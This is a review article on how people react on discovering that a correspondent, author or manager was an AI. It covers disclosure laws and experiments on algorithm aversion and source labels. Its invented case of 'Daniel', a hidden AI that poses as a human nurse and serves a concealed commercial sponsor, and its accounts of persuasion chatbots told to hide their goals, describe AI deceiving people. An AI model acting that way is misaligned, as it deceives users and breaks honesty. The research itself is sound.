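# How people react on learning that an interlocutor, author or manager was an AI

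## Ways of finding out that the other party was an AI

AI systems now answer customers, keep people company, write books and assess staff. People often know that they are dealing with an AI, but some find out only afterwards. Research in psychology, law and computer science, along with several public scandals, gives some idea of how they react. A recurring question is whether people object to the AI itself or to the deception. It is hard to answer, partly because "finding out that it was an AI" covers several different events.

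In an invented case, Ruth, a retired bookkeeper, joins a language-exchange site to practise her Spanish and writes to Daniel for a month before learning that he is an AI. During that month, Daniel says he is a nurse in Valencia, corrects her verbs, asks after her sister, and twice mentions how pleased his mother is with her hearing aids.

Ruth can learn up to three things from that discovery. The first is that Daniel was not human. The second is that somebody lied, since there is no nurse and no mother, and whoever set Daniel up let Ruth believe in both. The third is that the correspondence may have had a hidden purpose, as perhaps a hearing-aid company paid for all of it. These three things don't always occur together. If the company had hired a person to play Daniel, Ruth would still have met the lie and the hidden purpose, but no AI would have been involved. The company would then be a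 hidden human sponsor, meaning a person or organisation that secretly directs or pays for a contact that seems to be something else. In the original version, Daniel is a hidden AI, meaning one that people take for a human, and whoever put it to work is its deployer.

### Four routes to the knowledge

Advance disclosure means telling people before or during the contact that the other party is an AI. Most experiments use it because it is easy to arrange and requires no deception, but it is also the method least like a discovery. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a control group saw none. In every group, 98–99% of people said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot,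 so almost nobody learned this from the label. In the control group, 29.5% remembered seeing a label that had never been there.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had explicitly identified it as a chatbot. Studies of advance disclosure therefore need to ask people what they believed, as well as record what they were shown.

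In late disclosure, the deployer tells people after the contact that they were dealing with an AI. In research this usually happens at the debrief, when researchers explain the study at its end and reveal any deception. *Who are you?* (2026) used an AI built to impersonate a particular person in a guessing game, with ethics approval to keep it secret. The researchers included an ordinary decoy round to protect the secret. Afterwards they interviewed the players, asked whether they had suspected an AI, and then read out a scripted debrief. Asking before the debrief matters because people who already know the answer may well overestimate how much they had guessed.

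*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, gave people an AI chat partner designed to win their trust, and measured that trust before revealing the AI. The debrief also explained that an ethics board had approved the deception and that Americans had reported losing over $4 billion to scams of this kind. People in a study have agreed to take part in research and hear a decent reason for the deception as soon as they learn of it, so their reactions are probably milder than those of people whom a company has fooled for its own benefit. In public cases of late discovery, such as the Koko peer-support episode and the covert AI experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview, nobody had signed up for a laboratory session with a debrief.

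Ruth might instead hear about Daniel from a journalist, a former employee of the site or another user. This is third-party exposure, where someone other than the party that used the AI reveals it. It plausibly makes things worse for the deployer, who had a month to own up and didn't. Such exposure can also happen on a small scale and before any harm. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined marketplace reviews that accused books of being AI-written, and found a small number of books that several reviewers had accused independently. A shopper who reads those reviews learns of the AI use, or a rumour of it, from strangers.

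The reviewers themselves had relied on the remaining method, their own suspicion, often with little evidence. Of the 36 coded reviews, four cited visible AI output, such as generated images in a colouring book, three cited an author whom the reader could not trace, and one cited a change from the author's known style. More often, reviewers complained that the prose was generic and the content shallow, but many books by humans have the same faults.

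How far suspicion can drift from fact is clearest in a setting with no AI to discover. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from a crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors did all the counselling without AI assistance. A language model picked out 1,157 conversations, 1.5% of the total, in which the client suspected an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. About two thirds of the suspicions arose in the first half of the conversation. Clients grew doubtful when counsellors left questions unanswered, repeated themselves, wrote impersonally or took a long time to reply, all of which a tired human with several chats open might also do. Nearly all these clients were presumably wrong. (Shah and colleagues cannot rule out that a counsellor occasionally used a text generator in secret, and some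 clients may have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages.)

Suspicion therefore differs from the other routes in that it can produce the whole reaction even when the other party is not an AI. It can also soften the reaction to a later disclosure, because somebody who has half guessed learns less from it.

### Interlocutor, author, manager

Daniel and Ruth wrote back and forth, and she gave him time, confidences and news of her sister. If he had been the author of a Spanish textbook instead, she would have given money and attention, and the text would have been the same after she found out as before. Because the text stays the same, reactions to authors are easier to study than reactions to interlocutors. A researcher can show everyone one text, vary the name on it, and measure the label effect, which is the change in how people rate the same content when they are told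 that an AI, not a human, produced it. This is harder with an interlocutor because people who know they are talking to a machine may talk differently, which changes the conversation.

A manager has power over the worker. If the site employed Ruth as a tutor, and "Daniel" assigned her pupils, scored her lessons and eventually dropped her, she could not simply close the window. On learning that Daniel was software, she would have practical reasons to ask whether anyone had looked at her case and whom she could appeal to. In many real workplaces, the software is never presented as a person. Workers may know that a system exists but not how much it decides, so they often discover the extent of its role rather than its existence.

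### What the studies measure

"How did people react?" can mean at least five things, and a finding about one says little about the others.

Surprise is the simplest reaction to ask about. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports asking people after the debrief whether they were surprised that one of their chat partners was an AI, and whether knowing it would have changed their responses. People can be surprised without minding, and their answers to the second question are guesses about a conversation that never took place.

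Trust depends on whom the question is about. The same study asked separately about trust in the chat partner and about whether most people keep their promises. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers gave people a conversational agent with a hidden incentive, revealed the incentive, and asked again how competent, benevolent and honest they found AI assistants in general, to see whether one bad experience affected their view of all such assistants. Ruth might lose faith in Daniel, in the site, in chatbots, or in anyone she meets online.

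Felt betrayal is the sense that someone you relied on has broken your trust. It requires an existing relationship, so you are much more likely to find it after a month of letters than after a ten-minute chat with a stranger.

Moral outrage combines anger at a perceived wrong with a wish to see someone blamed or punished, but one can increase without the other. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, one group saw both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the policy it would argue for. Compared with people who saw only the label, they found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Their anger was not significantly higher, and average anger in every group was between 1.7 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale. The people who saw the instructions seem to have disapproved without much anger, so whether they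 were "outraged" depends on which measure one uses.

On the Indian helpline, 250 of the 1,157 clients who suspected that their counsellor was an AI said outright that they did not want one, and two said they would prefer one. Most of the rest gave no clear view. Counsellors reassured clients that they were human in 975 conversations, after which 55% of the clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered back to the client's problem without answering, and just over half of those clients kept pressing, ended the conversation or showed frustration. The counsellors chose how to respond, so reassurance may not explain the difference. Still, the results suggest that avoiding the question can itself put clients off, even when the honest answer would have been welcome.

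### Telling anger at the AI from anger at the lie

In most real discoveries, people learn the three pieces of news at once. Some debriefs also give them together. The one in the romance-scam study told people within a few sentences that a partner was an AI, that the researchers had deceived them, and why. If people are upset after reading that, nobody can tell which part upset them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr partly separated the effect of learning that a chatbot is an AI from the effect of learning its hidden purpose. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any label and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with an AI label. When people also saw its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. In this experiment, people reacted to the hidden purpose rather than to the fact that the chatbot was an AI. But nearly everyone already knew it was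 an AI, so the experiment cannot show how people react when that is news. The instructions also included an order to conceal the persuasive goal, so people learned about the purpose and the planned concealment together.

To put anger down to the AI itself, a researcher needs four cases.

| Ruth's correspondent | Not human? | Did someone lie? | Hidden purpose or sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest human: a real nurse who wants to practise his English | No | No | No |
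| Honest AI: a practice partner that the site labels from the first message | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden AI: Daniel as Ruth met him | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Hidden human sponsor: a person whom the hearing-aid company pays to play Daniel | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose, as an invented example, that people rate their anger from 1 to 7, and the averages are 1.5 for an honest human, 2 for an honest AI, 5 for a hidden AI and 4.5 for a human who hides a sponsor. The honest AI raises anger by only half a point over the honest human. Hiding the AI adds 3 points (5 minus 2), and hiding the sponsor also adds 3 (4.5 minus 1.5). In this example, people dislike machines slightly and deception a lot, and they resent deception equally from humans and machines. If hiding the AI had added 4 points instead, the extra point would be outrage specific to being fooled by a machine. A researcher who compared only the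 hidden AI with the honest human would find a gap of 3.5 points and might wrongly conclude that people hate talking to machines.

Comparing a hidden AI with a hidden human works only if the rest of the story stays the same. A hidden AI that sells hearing aids and a hidden human who sways an election differ in far more than whether a machine was involved. The "often" in the table is also a problem, because every AI has a deployer with some reason for using it, and people who learn of a hidden AI may assume a sinister reason if they haven't been given one.

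### What the law requires people to be told

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and deployers must label deepfakes as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is narrower and forbids misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence a vote.

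European law is mainly concerned with disclosing that the other party is not human. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act. Under the guidelines, the duty to announce an AI interlocutor does not cover messages that a human properly reviews and sends, or systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so people may still find out late that an AI was involved.

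In the EU, then, Ruth should have known from Daniel's first message that he was an AI. In California, whether the law required disclosure would depend largely on the hearing aids. A separate rule there requires a clear notice on companion chatbots that a reasonable person would take for human, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists it as existing law. From 1 January 2027, large businesses in the state may not present a customer service chatbot as human, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the state's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will require employers from 1 July 2027 to notify workers when relying primarily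 on an automated system to discipline or dismiss them.

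## Experiments on algorithm aversion

Legislators who require an AI label assume that people care whether they are dealing with a machine. Psychologists were testing that assumption long before chatbots could pass for human, mostly with simple statistical models that made forecasts. One of their main findings was algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. In all of this work, participants knew from the start which forecasts, advice or decisions came from a machine.

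### Betting on a model that has made mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines why people often choose human experts over simple formulas, even though the formulas usually forecast better, by 10% on average in one review of 136 studies. The researchers suspected that people lose trust in an algorithm more readily than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route will probably excuse the error, but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

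In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for an MBA programme. They had to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The researchers told everyone that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions, and then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

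- The control group saw no forecasts at all.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned after each one how the student had really done.
- The model group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, with the same feedback.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's answer beside their own, along with the true result.

Everyone then had to make ten more forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their pay for all ten, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

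People were less likely to bet on the model after seeing it forecast. The published test statistics imply that the share betting on the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower in the model-and-human group than among people who had never seen it forecast. In a task about air travel, where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's, the gap was around 13 to 16 points. Most people in the model-and-human groups (610 of 741 across all five studies) had seen the model beat the human. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even these people were significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it forecast.

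People also judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own, although their own were larger. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had seen the model's forecasts. Average confidence in human forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own forecasts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

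Unrealistic expectations may have played a part. In one of the air-travel experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right by passenger numbers, but it got only 6 right. They also overrated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting 2, so high expectations alone can't explain why they lost trust only in the model. Participants also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes, which is reasonable when the algorithm is a fixed formula. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a survey of later work, reports that people can become less averse to an algorithm when it visibly learns or when they keep a little control over it.

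Before seeing any forecasts, people had more confidence in the model than in themselves, which is evidence against a general dislike of machines.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In its experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating numbers from a picture and predicting how popular songs would be or whether people would be attracted to each other.

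Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by how far people move their estimates towards it. Suppose somebody guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads advice of 170, and settles on 160. They have moved half the distance, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.5. If people give identical advice a weight of 0.5 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.3 when told it came from a person, they are showing algorithm appreciation.

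Whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues describe the 2015 result as applying to people who had seen an algorithm err. The control groups in the 2015 studies had not, and they too had more confidence in the model than in the human.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern when new participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. People bet on the model more readily against the stranger than others had against themselves, though this compares two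 separate experiments. But seeing the model err still reduced support for it against the stranger by about 24 points, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the aversion.

Algorithm aversion also depends on the task. In four online studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective (*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, 2019). In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that consumers expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. But people can change their minds about which tasks call for intuition or emotion. According to Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people were more likely to click on an advert for algorithmic dating advice when it presented data as the best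 way to choose a partner.

People preferred an algorithm's predictions about romantic attraction, although earlier studies had found that they relied on friends over software to recommend books, films and jokes. This may be because a prediction about who will like whom has a right answer that can be checked, whereas a good joke recommendation has to suit the particular person.

### Machines that make moral decisions

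The stakes in these tasks were mostly a few dollars. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked about decisions that could end or ruin a life. Each participant read about a human or a machine making such decisions, then rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job. The last column below gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings for humans and machines divided by the standard deviation.

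| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

These gaps are very large. With a *d* of 1.60, the machine would get the higher score in only about 13% of random pairings between a person who rated the machine and a person who rated the human.

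The surgery and drone stories described the human as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could itself lead people to favour the human. But when Bigman and Gray reran the drone study without those descriptions, the gap was still 1.03. People also objected to the machine when its decision turned out well, so they weren't simply assuming it would choose badly.

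Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions require a mind that can both think and feel, and see machines as lacking in both. Participants' ratings of the machine's mind statistically accounted for much of the gap. But people accepted a machine no more readily when the researchers made it seem more capable of feeling, which does not fit the part of the explanation about feeling. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion. Making it seem more expert also helped, but only when its advantage over humans was especially obvious.

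People can find a decision unacceptable without being angry about it. They are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is, a finding known as the algorithmic outrage deficit.

### Whether the aversion has lasted

All of these experiments predate ChatGPT. In 2025, three teams published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The three meta-analyses drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

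*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from studies with about 119,000 people and found an average *d* of −0.15, where a negative value means people favoured the human. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average of −0.21. With an effect of that size, a person judging the AI would give a higher rating than a person judging the human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

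The aversion has also shrunk, from an average of −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards in Zehnle and colleagues' published analysis. In the later period, people's beliefs about the AI were about as favourable as their beliefs about the human (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured the human. This may mean that people now accept that a machine is competent but still like it less than a human.

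These averages are small, but results vary widely between studies. By the same analysis, a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to predict which way a study would go. People preferred the AI (0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task needed no personal tailoring. Otherwise they preferred the human (−0.50). According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and identifying a painting's period.

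In their pooled results, Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion of −0.27 when the AI's rival was an expert, and essentially none when the rival was not. Aversion did not differ significantly between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26). This weakens Castelo and colleagues' case but doesn't refute it, because their case depends on how objective the task seems to the participant, and the researchers who coded the studies may have seen it differently. Aversion was −0.38 when each participant judged both an AI and a human, and −0.19 when each judged only one. Putting the two side by side may encourage people to find a difference.

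Evidence on language models is thin. The studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled came out between 2002 and 2023, so few can have tested anything like a modern chatbot. Li and colleagues found that, with other features held constant, people accepted general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT more readily than specialised systems, by 0.28 standard deviations, and that acceptance rose over time. Both findings suggest that aversion to language models is weaker than aversion to older systems, but only 37 of the 287 results concerned general-purpose AI. Acceptance was lower for moral tasks (by 0.20) and when the AI acted by itself instead of advising (by 0.34), which is broadly consistent with Bigman and Gray's work.

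The evidence on human-like AI is the most relevant to a chatbot posing as a person, but it is contradictory. Castelo and colleagues found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to understand emotion more as humans do. Li and colleagues found that people were less accepting of AI that looked or talked like a human, but this finding rests on only 18 results. Zehnle and colleagues found no significant difference.

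### From preference to discovery

These experiments compare two of Ruth's possible correspondents, the honest human and the honest AI. They suggest she would have liked an openly labelled AI practice partner slightly less than a human one, and perhaps no less if she only wanted her verbs corrected. They measure preference, so they can't show how angry she would be about Daniel. Nobody in these studies had confided in a machine by mistake. Participants who distrusted the statistical model could also bet on their own judgment instead, while Ruth never had a choice.

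One guess based on the betting experiments is that Ruth may hold Daniel's occasional mistakes against him more once she learns that he was software. At the time, she presumably put them down to tiredness or haste. But a month of useful corrections could instead persuade her that the software was good. To find out, researchers would have to let people judge the work first and only then reveal that a machine did it, which none of these experiments did.

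Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the algorithms make mistakes. They included cases where people don't see the algorithm at all, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. They did not test how those patients would feel on learning that an algorithm had been used.

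## Experiments that change only what people are told about the source

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants chose between a model and a human who had made different forecasts, so their choice depended partly on the forecasts themselves. Experiments on the label effect avoid this problem by giving everyone the same text and randomly choosing who is told that an AI wrote it. Any reliable difference in ratings must then come from the label.

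These experiments usually require lying to some participants. If an AI wrote the text, readers who were told that a human wrote it learn the truth only at the debrief. Researchers who use only true labels avoid this, but they then compare different texts as well as different labels. The most informative design uses texts by humans and texts by an AI, and shows each text under both labels. In all of these experiments, people see the label before or while they read, so the evidence concerns advance disclosure.

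### Medical advice from a doctor, an AI or both

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people four short exchanges in which a patient asked a question online and received an answer. The questions were about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. A third of the participants read that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had written them together. Only the third description was true, because ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it.

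People rated the advice as more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) when they thought it came from a physician than when they thought it came from an AI. They found it equally easy to understand. Telling people that the advice came from a physician and an AI together didn't help, as ratings were still lower than for the physician alone, by 0.26 for empathy and 0.29 for reliability.

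To see what a *d* of 0.27 amounts to, pick one person at random from each group and subtract the rating under the AI label from the rating under the human label. If ratings are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, these differences average 0.27 standard deviations. Their own standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, because the variances of the two ratings add up (1 + 1 = 2). The human-labelled rating is the higher one whenever the difference is above zero, which has a probability of

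Φ(0.27 ÷ 1.41) = Φ(0.19) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. So the human label wins in about 58% of random pairs and loses in about 42%. Somebody who saw a single rating and had to guess which of the two labels that person had read would be right only about 55% of the time. The effect is real but small, and many people who think they are reading an AI's advice rate it highly.

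Reis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found the same pattern. They also asked how willing people would be to follow the advice, and the gap was slightly larger, at 0.31 or more. At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% of both the physician group and the AI group did so, so people in the AI group were less willing to follow the advice but no less curious about the service. All the participants were judging answers to somebody else's question, and a person with a worrying symptom might react differently.

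### Support in a bad moment

Researchers have run many label experiments on emotional support, which Koko's users were also seeking. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Regardless of the actual source, the researchers told some recipients that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI.

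In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI's replies made people feel more heard, meaning more understood, validated and valued. The AI was better at identifying the person's emotions, and it offered comfort without giving too many practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had written the reply, regardless of who had written it. When the replies were labelled truthfully, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the human and the AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The human writers had no training in giving support, so the AI's replies may have looked better than they would have beside a counsellor's.

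Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people on how people react to replies labelled as human or AI. In one, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. The same AI model wrote every reply under the same instructions, though the wording differed because each reply responded to that person's own story.

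People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathetic (*d* = 0.34). They also reported more mutual warmth, energy and trust (*d* = 0.43). Across the studies, replies labelled as human produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held for short and long replies and across different waiting times and language models.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people, and found a somewhat larger gap in empathy ratings (*d* = 0.47). People who knew that an AI had replied rated the reply lower than the other group did, but still gave it more than 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

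The strongest evidence against a general penalty comes from a study of relationship advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*) took 50 pieces of advice by humans and 50 by GPT-4, all written to a friend facing a break-up, and showed them with a human label, an AI label or no label. The table gives average satisfaction on a five-point scale for the groups that saw a label.

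| | Readers told that a human wrote it | Readers told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| An AI wrote it | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Labeling the advice as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.12 points when a human had written it and by 0.22 when an AI had. The AI's advice scored higher than the human advice by 0.49 points when both were labeled human and by 0.39 when both were labeled AI. Authorship therefore affected satisfaction more than the label did, and with accurate labels the AI's advice scored higher (3.91 to 3.64).

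The label effect in this experiment, which had a final sample of 641 people, was too small to be significant by the researchers' strict standard. Many participants had hardly noticed the label, and the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 because they could not correctly recall what they had been told. In a second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21). The effect on overall quality is almost the same size as the medical effects. Labels in small print may have little effect because people overlook them.

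### Choosing a human and then preferring the AI

The label may also affect whom people turn to for support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave people two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants imagined a painful event, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. They repeatedly chose a deck, read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. Later studies used better human replies or the participants' own experiences.

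| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Hand-picked writers and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, on their own experiences | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

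The last column gives the AI's lead in ratings on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. In all four studies, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The preference for humans was moderate, and in the two studies with adults online, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

These studies used true labels, so they can't isolate the effect of the label. The AI's lead shrank sharply when the human replies were better, which suggests that much of the lead in the first two studies came from weak human writing. Low expectations may explain another part. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people thought support from an AI was more empathetic than they had expected, which made it seem more effective. People were also less afraid of being judged after support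 from an AI than from a human, so knowing that the other party is a machine can have advantages.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people compare AI and human replies to other people's experiences. These readers found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when they knew which ones were the AI's and when the human writers were trained crisis responders. The label effect therefore means that the same reply would have scored somewhat higher under a human name, but people who know who wrote each reply can still prefer the AI's.

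### Stories and poems

Early results for creative writing were mixed, even though readers often value a story as one person's expression. In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports a much larger programme by the same team of 16 experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, people read a text by ChatGPT and were told it came from either an AI or a human, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

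The team spent much of the programme trying to shrink or increase the penalty, as an *Online Appendix* describes. They switched the narrator from first to third person, replaced human characters with animals, aliens or robots, and asked readers to judge a story's coherence instead of its artistry. They also had some readers start with an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. Nothing they tried had a consistent effect. Alien characters reduced the penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment but not in two repeats.

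To test whether the AI label merely drew attention to faults in ChatGPT's stories, the team took five winning stories from a writing competition, all by humans, and told 1,572 people that the author was a human, an AI, or a human using an AI. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and so did the label that mentioned both. Because false labels made even prize-winning human work less appealing, the marketplace reviewers who accuse books of being AI-written may be driving readers away from some human authors.

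*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers gave argumentative essays and stories lower ratings on average when told that AI had helped write them, especially if the AI had generated new content. Ratings of the same piece also often varied more after disclosure.

### Whether labels change what people do

People lose nothing by giving an AI a low rating, and they may do so while treating it much as they would a human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) tested behaviour directly in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Over many rounds, players can build trust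 or punish a partner who lets them down.

Participants played a game with a human or a bot, after receiving true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. People stayed wary even as the bots kept cooperating. Unlike someone rating a text, a player who distrusts a bot will make different moves, and the bot will respond to them. The researchers could keep the bot's strategy the same but couldn't control how the game unfolded, so a small initial suspicion could grow as play continued. These bots were game-playing algorithms that did not chat, and people may be more forgiving of a modern chatbot that can explain itself.

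According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, many participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an AI's immediately. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even though nobody would answer it.

Other behaviour hardly changes. An AI label did not stop political messages from persuading people, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, and the messages moved views by almost 10 percentage points on average. That fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that their chatbot was just as persuasive with a label. In one of the creative-writing experiments, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. (That experiment also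 found no clear effect of the basic label on the story's appeal, so it is weak evidence that behaviour and ratings come apart.)

Whether the source is labelled as an AI or a human seems to matter most when people need something from it, such as care or cooperation. The label seems to matter less for arguments, which people can judge on their content.

### What the penalty reflects

People might mark down an AI's message because they think little effort went into it, because they doubt its sincerity, or because an AI has never lost a father or been through a break-up. Rubin and colleagues tested the last explanation most directly. They had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding a person's feelings, sharing those feelings, or caring about the person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they thought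 a human or an AI had written them, but preferred the sharing and caring replies when they thought a human had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern in people's ratings.

Some of this penalty looks more like a sensible inference than a prejudice. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or been in similar situations. A reader who knows that the author is an AI has a good reason to say no. "I know how you feel" is informative only if the speaker does know, so the same sentence can be less informative when it comes from a machine.

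The main evidence on sincerity is Raj and colleagues' work on authenticity. In every experiment where they measured authenticity, readers found the text less authentic under an AI label, and adjusting for this eliminated the label's effect on overall ratings. But the researchers did not randomize how authentic readers found a story. Readers who dislike a story for another reason may also rate it as less authentic, in which case the adjustment would overstate the role of authenticity. The researchers also tested whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, and this did not explain the lower ratings.

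The evidence on effort is contradictory. In some of the creative-writing experiments, adjusting for perceived effort removed or reversed the penalty. But participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than the human ones, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. They may have judged effort by how polished the reply was, or answered as if the AI were a person. Perceived effort was more closely tied to empathy ratings for human replies than for the AI's, and the difference was significant in two of the studies. This suggests that people value effort most when it requires some sacrifice from the other person.

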